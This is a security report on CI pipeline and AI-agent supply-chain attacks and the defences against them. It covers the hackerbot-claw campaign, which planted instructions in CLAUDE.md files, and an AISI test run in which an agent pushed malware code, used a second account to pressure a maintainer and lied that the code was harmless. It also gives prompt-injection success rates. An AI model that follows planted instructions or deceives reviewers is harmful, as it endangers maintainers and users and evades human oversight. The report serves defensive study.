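The documentation repository at Fernhill, the invented company, had the first of these, a shared secret, and the weaker of the company's two review rates. An attacker can use a shared secret through a pwn request without getting anything merged. The other three usually require the attacker to change what the repository releases.

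### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, an attacker reached thousands of pipelines by altering `tj-actions/changed-files`, a small build action that lists which files a pull request or commit has changed. According to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the altered action could expose access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens and private encryption keys.

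Investigators later traced the attack back through several other projects:

1. The attacker exploited a workflow in SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code, and stole a token.
2. A SpotBugs maintainer was also active in reviewdog, an automated code review project, and the attacker got into reviewdog next.
3. The attacker altered a reviewdog build action. A lesser-known tj-actions tool, `eslint-changed-files`, used that action, and its pipeline probably leaked a token for tj-actions.
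4. The attacker altered `changed-files`, which then ran in other people's pipelines and could write their secrets into build logs.

Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* identified the SpotBugs workflow as the starting point. The third step is less certain. Cycode, a security company, called it likely but not fully confirmed, and CISA said only that the reviewdog compromise may have enabled the later one.

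Cycode estimated that 23,000 repositories had been exposed to the altered action. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* puts the number affected at 218, just under 1% of that. Presumably 23,000 projects used the action and it did some damage in 218 of them. The attacker's target was the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, so most of the 218 were bystanders.

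Careful review at any of those projects would not have helped, because the malicious code never appeared in their pull requests. Their developers had chosen to trust `changed-files`, and through it they also depended on SpotBugs, which many of them had probably never considered.

### Counting hackerbot-claw's victims

The tj-actions attacker needed one weak workflow to start. In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched for such workflows across many projects. Its profile, which included a request for cryptocurrency donations, described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which is sensibly cautious because an attacker can write anything in a profile.

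On 1 March, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned open-source maintainers that the campaign was running its own code in vulnerable pipelines and stealing credentials. Most of its attempts either used pwn requests or targeted workflows that inserted an outsider's text into a command. In two repositories, it planted instructions for Claude instead.

Accounts differ on how many attempts worked. Sharma gives three counts in one article: at least four of seven targets, at least six, and five of seven. Cohen confirms three of six. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report from inside Datadog, a software company that was targeted, and count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories.

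The disagreement is easier to settle one repository at a time.

| Repository | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | The attacker stole a token and took over the repository | The maintainers' own report |
| `datadog-iac-scanner` | The attacker ran a command and pushed a harmless branch | The maintainers' own report |
| awesome-go | The attacker's code ran and sent out a token | Sharma and Cohen |
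| Akri | The attacker's code ran | Sharma and Cohen |
| Microsoft's `ai-discovery-agent` | The attacker's code probably ran | Sharma infers it from a long delay in the job; Cohen calls it unconfirmed |
| RustPython | A command started but failed | Sharma, from the build log |
| `ambient-code/platform` | Claude refused the planted instructions | Sharma, from the job's records |
| `datadog-agent` | Claude refused the planted instructions | The maintainers' own report |

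If a project counts as compromised when the attacker's code ran successfully in its pipeline, the best-supported count is four, and Microsoft's repository is probably a fifth. Cohen's total is lower because Datadog had not yet confirmed its case. The harm varied widely. Trivy lost control of its repository, while at Datadog the attacker left a branch with a harmless commit.

Datadog screens pull requests with a language model, which raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious one opened. The attacker's command had run 16 seconds before the alert, but it failed. A second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded. Datadog's branch rules then kept the attacker away from the main code and the release labels, and the job held no critical secrets.

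In `ambient-code/platform`, the attacker replaced the project's `CLAUDE.md` file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack and warned the maintainers, and did so again when the attacker tried a subtler version. Sonnet 4.5 had followed both instruction files in GitInject's tests, so the newer model may be better at recognising such attacks. But this attack may also have been easier to recognise, because the attacker asked for conspicuous things, including an unauthorised change to the README and a fake approval.

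Claude's refusal and Datadog's branch rules both worked, so Sharma's claim that the refusal was the only defence that did seems too strong. The `ambient-code` workflow also limited Claude to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments, so if Claude had been fooled, it could have posted the fake approval but not changed the code.

### How Trivy's users were affected

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of organisations run it in their pipelines. The project was well known, but one of its workflows, which Robert dates to October 2025, escaped attention. A scanner run by the security company BoostSecurity flagged the workflow's flaw that November, three months before anyone exploited it.

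On 27 February, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request that started the workflow, then closed the request about a minute later. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) concludes this is probably when the attacker got the token. Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw's pull request a day later, which also ran code in that workflow. A Trivy maintainer believes the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. In either case, the attacker could steal the token without anyone at Trivy approving or merging the pull request.

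The attacker then used all four ways out. The token belonged to aqua-bot, an Aqua automation account. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) infers from the stored secret's name that the token gave access to repositories, not just to Trivy's workflow. The attacker deleted years of Trivy's releases and published an altered version of its code editor extension. According to Cohen, that extension started five AI coding assistants on developers' computers and used them to collect credentials.

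Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing the incident on 1 March, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced by GCVE, the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

The attacker returned on 19 March and moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's main build action, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and a pipeline that uses a tag runs whatever it points to at the time. Other companies' pipelines therefore started running malicious code without any change to their own files. The attacker also used the aqua-bot account that day to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

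Aqua says it contained the attack within about three hours, but it advises anyone who ran the main build action during an almost 12-hour period to treat their secrets as exposed. The attacker published two more malicious versions on 22 March, this time on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software.

Aqua's commercial product was unaffected because it takes in changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. A user who waited a day before installing new releases would also have avoided version 0.69.4. Waiting would not have protected a pipeline that used the moved tags, because those tags still carried old version numbers but now pointed to new code.

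The effects also reached organisations that used Trivy in only a few places. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of its projects included the action. Apache staff responded by disabling actions they had allowed because GitHub had verified the creators. Aqua was a genuine creator, but verification could not detect that someone else had its credentials.

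### Trusted names and too many changes

Reviewers tend to read a stranger's first contribution closely and skim weekly automated updates. An agent can make them less careful by submitting changes under a name they trust or by submitting a great many changes.

The documentation attack that Microsoft observed on a fork relied on trust in the project's bot. An issue gave the bot step-by-step instructions to find a page, change it and open a pull request. A maintainer would then have received a pull request from the bot that appeared to add diagnostics. Microsoft also points out that automation might have merged it.

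An agent can also build a reputation of its own. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an account called Kai Gritun, which opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of its creation. Maintainers merged several of them, and the agent cited those when it emailed other maintainers to offer paid work. Nothing in the article suggests that the code was malicious. Even so, a record of accepted changes gives maintainers weaker evidence of commitment if an agent can build one in two weeks, rather than the months it used to take a person.

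GitHub heard similar concerns from the maintainers of OpenClaw, whose lessons include "Reputation became an attack surface". One maintainer uses Copilot to review every pull request from an AI. This saves time, but one model's mistake may get past another before a person looks.

Such tools are hard to avoid because there are so many changes to review. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, most of them from its own staff. If a screening tool wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless changes, Datadog's security team would have to check about 100 false alarms a week, with perhaps one real attack among them in a bad week. A volunteer who maintains a small project may get far fewer changes but still have less time for each than Datadog's team does.

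### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a small open-source project by arguing with its reviewers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the agent and disclosed the incident on 4 August.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

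By those figures, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) included such an action. The percentages are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. Some agents found accounts and instructions that other agents had left on GitHub, so the runs weren't independent, and the test conditions were unusual:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so none of them had to break out of the test environment.
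- It had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which the public versions have.
- In some runs, the agents received the wrong instructions, which made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. Agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with the right instructions.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or to leave outside systems alone.

The most serious case involved myNetwork, a program that scans networks. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent had found the developer's email domain in the test network's records and wrongly concluded that the project was part of the challenge. The agent opened a pull request with code that would download malware. It also emailed developers and planted instructions for coding agents in an issue on another of the developer's projects.

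Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas with no role in the project, came across the pull request and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships that summer, and that he was looking for projects to help with so he could improve his GitHub profile.

The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude for a second opinion and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the pull request for security reasons.

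Even checking the code carried some risk. According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious third party tested the code. If Demir had tried it on his ordinary computer, he might have become the first victim.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

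*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Confusion about the test is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

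In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from the prompt AISI published that the models had found loopholes in their instructions and hadn't broken any rules. This is a fair criticism of the prompt, but whether the models broke rules would have made little difference to the maintainer. A criminal with a model whose filters were off could also give an agent a goal and leave out the rules.

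### A dangerous change at Snowflake

Reviewers can also miss a dangerous change that nobody intended as an attack. In June 2026, a research agent run by the security company Wiz found one in Snowflake's public repository for software that connects programs built on Microsoft's .NET to Snowflake's data service. One of the repository's workflows copied new issues into Jira, where Snowflake tracks its work.

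The workflow had handled issue titles safely until a pull request merged on 18 June replaced that code with a version that let anyone run commands on the runner by opening an issue. The workflow also had a condition that appeared to limit who could start it but was always true. Five days after the merge, Wiz (2026) used the flaw to obtain a Jira credential that could read projects on engineering, security compliance and reported vulnerabilities. Snowflake fixed the workflow the same day, replaced the credential the next day and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

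When Wiz published the finding in August, it said GitHub's Copilot Autofix had written the flaw, and withdrew that claim within hours. In its corrected post, Wiz says it is unclear whether AI helped write the change, but maintains that Copilot checked the pull request and missed the problem. GitHub says a person wrote the flaw and Copilot Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to those changes, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*.

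The confusion arose because GitHub had combined the pull request's commits into one. Copilot had helped with a different file, and the combined commit listed it as a co-author. Anyone using commit records to decide which changes need a closer look could likewise mistake human-written code for AI-written code, or the reverse.

There is stronger evidence that the automated check failed. GitHub's security scan examined the final version of the pull request, including the vulnerable workflow, and did not flag it. Any human review the change received also missed the problem. The unsafe commit dated from August 2025, almost ten months before the merge.

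### How dependable is human review?

At myNetwork, human review worked against an opponent that argued back. But one success is weak evidence of how often review works, since people who caught only half of such attacks would still have had an even chance of catching this one. The public record is also skewed, because it leaves out malicious changes that nobody has noticed. None of these cases provides a real figure to replace the invented ones for Fernhill.

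In the myNetwork case, the first person to object was a passer-by with some free time, and he almost decided not to. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware without him. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, where a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

Reviewers had no chance to stop many of the other attacks. At Trivy, awesome-go, Akri and Datadog, the attacker's code ran before anyone had agreed to merge it. The companies that used `changed-files` or Trivy's moved tags had no pull request to read. These attacks did far more damage than the attempt on myNetwork.

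Snowflake is the clearest case in which a reviewer could have caught dangerous code and apparently didn't. The code was visible for months, but it was a small change to a workflow that handled issue titles, and a reviewer would have needed to know how GitHub inserts text into commands to see the danger. Demir's task was easier in one respect, because code that downloads a hidden program looks suspicious to anyone who finds it.

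An AI reviewer can help with both kinds of problem. Claude supported Demir's judgement when two accounts told him he was wrong, and Datadog's tool detected an attack within seconds. But an attacker can also plant instructions for the AI reviewer. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that someone with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting a planted instruction past Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. A maintainer working alone is probably still better off with such a tool, as long as it can't merge anything itself.

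## Which limits on tokens, connectors and approvals break the chain?

An attacker's code can run before anyone reviews it, so companies also need to limit what an agent's token permits and what the agent can connect to, and to require a person's approval for certain actions.

Some of these limits work against a thief with a copied token, and others against an agent that follows planted text. At Fernhill, the invented company whose agent reads public issues and can merge documentation changes, a stranger has to plant text in an issue and get the agent to follow it. A thief who has copied the agent's token can go straight to the repositories, which adds an arrow to the map.

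| Control | Against a stolen token | Against a hijacked agent | Change to Fernhill's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | The agent can only propose documentation changes, or loses a repository |
| Short lifetimes | Limit how long a copy works | Almost no effect | None |
| Tokens bound to a key or address | Make most copies useless | No effect | The thief's arrow disappears |
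| A separate identity for each agent | Makes misuse easier to trace | Makes misuse easier to trace | None |
| Credential brokers | Make the token hard to copy | Help only if the broker refuses some requests | The thief's arrow disappears |
| Approval of connectors | Leaves fewer tokens to steal | Leaves fewer sources and tools | An arrow into the agent may disappear |

### Narrower permissions

A service applies a token's permissions to whoever sends the token, so narrowing those permissions helps against both attacks. Fernhill could withdraw the agent's permission to merge documentation. The agent would then propose changes, as it already does for the product, and a person would merge them. This would take someone a few minutes for every corrected typo.

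Limiting a token to certain repositories can fail if the company chooses them by how important they look. Suppose Fernhill's administrator decides that the agent needs only one repository and chooses the documentation repository, because mistakes there seem harmless. The agent loses access to the product repository, where review was already strict, but keeps access to the documentation repository, which is still a stranger's best route because its pipeline can publish the package with little review.

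OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tying access to individual tasks. When someone gives the agent a task, the company's software creates a token that records who asked and what the task allows. The agent's software then exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. An agent correcting a documentation page would receive no credentials that work on the product repository.

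Some mistakes fall within an agent's permissions. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice-processing agent finds that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which isn't part of its task. To prevent this, the company needs a check outside the agent that compares the payment with the task.

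Goel rates the security of scoped tokens as medium to high, but warns that companies need extra systems to manage them and that very narrow scopes complicate work. An agent may need more access halfway through a job. OpenAI advises pausing for a new decision at that point, which is safer but slower than quietly widening the token's scope.

### Short lifetimes and bound tokens

The Drift attacker used stolen tokens for at least ten days. If those tokens had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to keep getting new ones, or get the refresh tokens that produce them. Short lifetimes add little work when software renews the tokens, but an hour is still long enough for a program to copy a repository.

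Companies can bind tokens in two ways. The agent's software can sign each request with a private key, so that the service rejects any token that arrives without the right signature. OAuth has an extension for this called DPoP. The service can also accept the token only from listed network addresses.

A list of allowed IP addresses would probably have blocked most of the Drift attacker's requests to Salesforce, which came through Tor. It might not have stopped the attacker for long, because they had also been inside Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have sent requests from there. A signing key offers little protection if the thief can copy it along with the token, so it is safer in hardware or in a separate service that signs requests without revealing the key.

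Both methods work only if the service supports them. Address lists are also hard to maintain when agents run on cloud machines whose addresses change, and a list broad enough to cover a whole cloud provider would let in that provider's other customers.

### Separate identities and credential brokers

OpenAI advises companies to give agents identities separate from those of staff. If Fernhill ran one agent for documentation and another for the product, it could tell from its logs which one had made a change, and suspend one without stopping the other. For pipelines, Microsoft similarly recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with an alert when a key's use suddenly changes.

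Giving an agent its own identity lets the company grant it fewer permissions than any member of staff has, but somebody still has to choose those permissions. A separate identity doesn't make the agent harder to hijack, and it adds accounts to manage. An agent that several people share can also become a confused deputy, so the company needs a record of who asked for each action.

A credential broker keeps the token away from the agent. The agent sends the broker a request to merge a change, and the broker adds the token, forwards the request to GitHub and returns the result. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code, planted text could make the agent read its API key because the key was in the agent's process. If a broker outside that process had held the key, the agent would have had no key to read.

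Some brokers instead issue short-lived tokens to the agent's software. This keeps the long-lived credential safe, but an attacker may still copy a short-lived one. OpenAI points out that stopping a broker from issuing tokens does not cancel those already in use.

A broker that passes on every request gives no protection against a hijacked agent. Fernhill's broker could refuse any merge that changes the files controlling a build, or allow only five merges a day. Someone would have to write those rules and deal with the legitimate work they block. The broker would also hold many credentials in one place, as Drift did, so a break-in there could be worse than the theft of one agent's token.

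### Approving connectors

An administrator can prevent some attacks by refusing a connection. If Fernhill's agent couldn't read public issues, a stranger couldn't give it instructions, but the company would also lose one of the agent's most useful jobs.

OpenAI recommends keeping a registry of approved connectors that records who owns each one, which agents may use it and what it can do, and using a gateway to block connectors that aren't listed. Approval can't be permanent, because an update may let a read-only connector make changes. Administrators also need to review connectors in combination. One that reads customer records and one that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can send the records out.

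Too many refusals can make security worse. Clinton (2026) argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that people who are told "no" connect agents anyway, where the security team can't see them. Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer, benefits when companies approve agents, but the Vercel breach did start with a small AI tool that one employee used. A company can block unapproved apps from its own Slack or Google accounts, but it can't easily stop someone from pasting material from those accounts into a personal one.

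### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three stops an agent from leaking the data to whoever wrote the text. But the attack on Fernhill's package doesn't need to steal private data, so checking for the trifecta could miss it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

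- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them.

| Property removed | What Fernhill would change | What it would lose |
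|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads only text written by trusted staff | Automatic handling of public bug reports |
| B | The agent can't read private channels or change any repository whose pipeline holds a powerful credential | Help with most product work |
| C | The agent drafts changes and messages, and a person submits them | Speed, and somebody's time |

Preventing the agent from reading public issues would stop attackers from using them to give it instructions, although an attacker with a trusted colleague's Slack account could still instruct it. Blocking the agent's access to sensitive systems would cut it off from both repositories, which count as sensitive as long as their pipelines can publish. A third option is to require a person to approve the agent's changes to those repositories.

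The rule is easy to misapply because it protects Fernhill only if someone counts the systems that the agent's actions lead to, as well as those it can access directly. Suppose Fernhill disconnects Slack and limits the agent to public issues and documentation. The agent reads untrusted text and makes changes, but it passes the rule because it appears to have no access to anything sensitive. A stranger can still reach customers' computers through the documentation pipeline.

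Meta applies the rule to each session, the period in which the model works from one context. Starting again with an empty context removes a stranger's text, but that protection is lost if the agent saved anything from the earlier session in its memory or a shared file. Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. For example, an agent could research a question on the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

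Meta presents the rule as an addition to ordinary precautions such as least privilege. An agent with only two of the properties can still give a user false information or make a mistake.

### A reader and a writer

Fernhill could keep both tasks by splitting its agent in two. A reader agent would read public issues but have no access to the repositories, and a writer agent would change the documentation without seeing any issues.

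The reader still has to pass instructions to the writer, and if it does so in a summary, the original problem returns. Suppose a stranger files an issue asking Fernhill to point its download link to a different site. Even a reader that hasn't been hijacked would include that request in an accurate summary, and the writer might act on it with no indication that it came from a stranger.

A safer handover uses a form with fixed fields, each of which accepts only values from a set list. An ordinary program would check the form and reject any other value.

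| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Problem | Broken link, spelling mistake, outdated command, other |
| Page | One of 200 existing pages |
| Urgency | Low, normal, high |

This form allows 4 × 200 × 3 = 2,400 different messages. An attacker who completely controlled the reader could choose any of them, but could not add a sentence or a web address. At most, they could make the writer look for a problem that doesn't exist, perhaps many times.

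One extra field could undo this. A "details" field would let instructions through again, and so would an issue number if the writer could use it to open the issue. Aikido's tests have shown that an agent can follow planted text it fetched itself.

The form also leaves out useful information. The writer can find a broken link by testing the links on the page, but it may need the reporter's explanation to know what replaced an outdated command. Reports like that would have to go to a person. Fixed fields therefore suit sorting and routine repairs better than bugs like the one in the export example, where the developer needs the whole description.

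On Fernhill's map, the arrow from public issues would now end at the reader, and only one of the 2,400 messages could go further. The arrow from Slack would remain if the writer still took instructions from there.

### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking lets an agent use a stranger's text while limiting what that text can make it do. Software labels each piece of information with its source and checks the labels before allowing a sensitive action.

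CaMeL is one of several such designs in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do. It separates the steps an agent will take from the data it uses. At Fernhill, it might handle a documentation error like this:

1. A maintainer asks the agent to correct the page mentioned in a certain issue.
2. A model that sees only this request writes a plan: read the issue, find the page and the correction, edit the page, then merge the change.
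3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the issue and picks out the page and the correction.
4. An ordinary program carries out the plan and labels both values as coming from a stranger.
5. Before merging, the program checks Fernhill's rules. If they forbid merging a stranger's words without approval, it stops and asks someone.

Text in the issue can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never received that text. The text can still affect what the agent puts on the page, so the program checks the labels before merging. Even if the model that reads the issue follows a planted instruction, it has no tool for carrying out that instruction.

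Fides, another design in the survey, labels information by how secret and how trustworthy it is and enforces the labels while the agent works. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the details of a sensitive action, such as the recipient of a message.

With any of these designs, Fernhill's agent could still merge changes requested by staff but not changes based on public issues. The arrow from the agent to the documentation would remain, but a stranger would need a person's approval to use that path. But a thief with a copied token could bypass the checks by sending requests straight to GitHub.

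These checks hold up harmless work and also take time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, finds that existing methods can slow agents down substantially. It calls for lighter tracking and clear rules for when software may safely relax a label. For instance, Fernhill might let a stranger's spelling correction through, but it would need a reliable way to recognise one.

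Recent test results are encouraging. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL for agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded against it on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark. On a different benchmark, agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with safeguards on each agent separately. That seems a modest drop, but it doesn't show how much task completion fell on the benchmark where no attack succeeded.

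Labels also have to follow information that an agent has put in its own words. An agent might read a stranger's issue, save a conclusion in memory and act on it a week later. A program that searched for the stranger's exact words would find nothing. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for similar meaning, signs that text influenced a decision and links through memory. In 400 test scenarios, it traced untrusted text to sensitive actions substantially better than Fides did. NeuroTaint examines records after the agent has finished, so it can help an investigator but can't stop a merge.

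### Would more resistant models be enough?

Companies need many of these restrictions because models don't always ignore planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

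The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.5% in coding scenarios, lower than in the other two kinds of scenario. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent, though a real attacker might get several. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, and with small changes, one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

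Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could develop an attack against the most resistant one available.

In a different test of Opus 4.5, strong attacks were much more likely to succeed when the attacker could keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had been independent, the formula for repeated attempts at Fernhill would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.

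Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models so that OpenAI can fix their weaknesses. OpenAI needed harder tests because its latest models had done so well on the usual ones.

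A perfect test score covers only the attacks that were tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios against Claude Code ten times each, and none succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack around the way the agent worked, without telling it to do anything harmful. The attack succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, also reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

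Better resistance would still help Fernhill a lot. If its agent obeyed only 2% of planted instructions, a stranger's chance of succeeding with one attempt through the documentation would fall from 80% to 1.6%. But the arrow would remain, and the company couldn't be sure that the 2% rate would hold for an untested attack.

Even perfect resistance to planted text would not stop a thief with a copied token, or an attacker who uses a developer's Slack account to request a harmful change. In the second case, the agent has to recognise that the request is harmful even though it appears to come from its own user. Opus 5.5 did well on the injection tests, but it refused malicious user requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

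### What a person's approval covers

Human approval helps most when an action is rare and its harm is visible. A person who knows that the agent is correcting a spelling mistake will probably refuse a request to email customer records. Approval also works when the model has failed completely, because a person makes the decision. It doesn't stop someone with a stolen token unless the service itself requires approval, because a thief can bypass the agent's software and use the service directly.

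The person approving an action needs to see it before it happens. In the competition, successful attacks usually left no trace in the agent's final answer, so someone who read only that answer would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it will change and where any data will go, most of which is missing from a prompt like "Use GitHub?"

Human approval slows the agent more than most other controls. Goel rates it high for security and low for the agent's independence, and warns of approval fatigue, when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. According to Heaton, Claude Code has used an automatic safety check by default instead of permission requests since mid-August 2026. This reduces interruptions, but the check can make mistakes too. A company could let the software handle routine steps and keep human approval for merges,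 releases and messages to outsiders.

Even a careful person's approval may cover less than they think. The approval screen usually shows one file or command, but what it does may depend on other files. If someone changes one of those files after the approval, the approved file or command still looks the same.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied commits from normal development in 20 public repositories. Of 542 commits that changed something the approved operation would read, 296 (55%) left the approved file itself unchanged. One repository accounted for 130 of them, but without it the share was still 44%. None of these commits was an attack, but a check on the approved file alone would have missed the relevant change in all 296.

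For a single run, the remedy is to approve a particular commit and run exactly that version. A standing approval, such as "always allow", has to last while the code changes, so the company would need to tie it to every repository file the operation reads and require a new approval when any of them changes. In Hossen's sample, about one commit in ten would have required a new approval, but the rate ranged from 2% to 47% depending on the type of operation.

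Someone also has to list the right files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do this, and their records covered all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the three failures, Claude Code left out every file that defined the cloud resources the operation would create. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that the approval software can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of the files it reads.

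Even a complete list covers only the files in the repository. A maintainer at Fernhill may read every word of a documentation change before approving it and still not know that merging it will start a job that can publish the company's package.

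## Which repository and build settings break the chain, and what do they cost?

An administrator can change the pipeline's settings so that a documentation change can't publish Fernhill's package. Fernhill then doesn't have to rely on a maintainer knowing about that risk. Such settings work regardless of what the agent has read or who approved its changes, but most of them slow people down or remove a useful feature.

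### Defences tested in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues measured this trade-off for a few settings. They took nine GitInject attacks that arrive through pull requests and had worked against an undefended repository, and repeated them with different defences. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code, to see how much each defence hindered legitimate work.

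| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded, out of nine | Ordinary tasks completed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| No stored checkout credential | 6 | 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction files stripped | 3 | 4 |
| Those three together | 2 | 4 |
| Those three and an author filter | 0 | 3 |

The checkout setting keeps the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` off the runner's disk. It stopped three of the four credential thefts and had no downside in these tests, so the researchers recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, even those without an AI agent. The fourth theft worked because it took the Gemini agent's API key from a running program, not from the disk. The setting had no effect on the four attacks that make a reviewer miss a flaw or the one that runs up the owner's AI bill, because none of them needs a credential.

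Restricting the agent's tools blocked the shell commands used in all four thefts. It did not stop the same four misleading reviews or the billing attack, and one ordinary task failed because it needed the shell.

Stripping instruction files means deleting Markdown files, including `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`, from the contributor's copy before the agent starts. This stopped all six attacks that used those files. The other three attacks put their text in the pull request's description and still worked.

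With all three defences in place, only one misleading review and the billing attack succeeded. The checkout setting and the stripped files would have stopped the others by themselves, so restricting tools added nothing against these nine attacks. It may still be worthwhile, because it limits what an agent can do if an untested attack gets through.

Stripping Markdown files may do more harm elsewhere. Fernhill's documentation might well be written in Markdown, in which case the defence would delete the pages the agent is supposed to check. The defence also needs maintenance, because Gemini's tool can load commands from another type of file and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in two programming languages. The researchers did not test these as attack routes, but they warn that a Markdown filter would miss them.

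### Why zero doesn't mean safe

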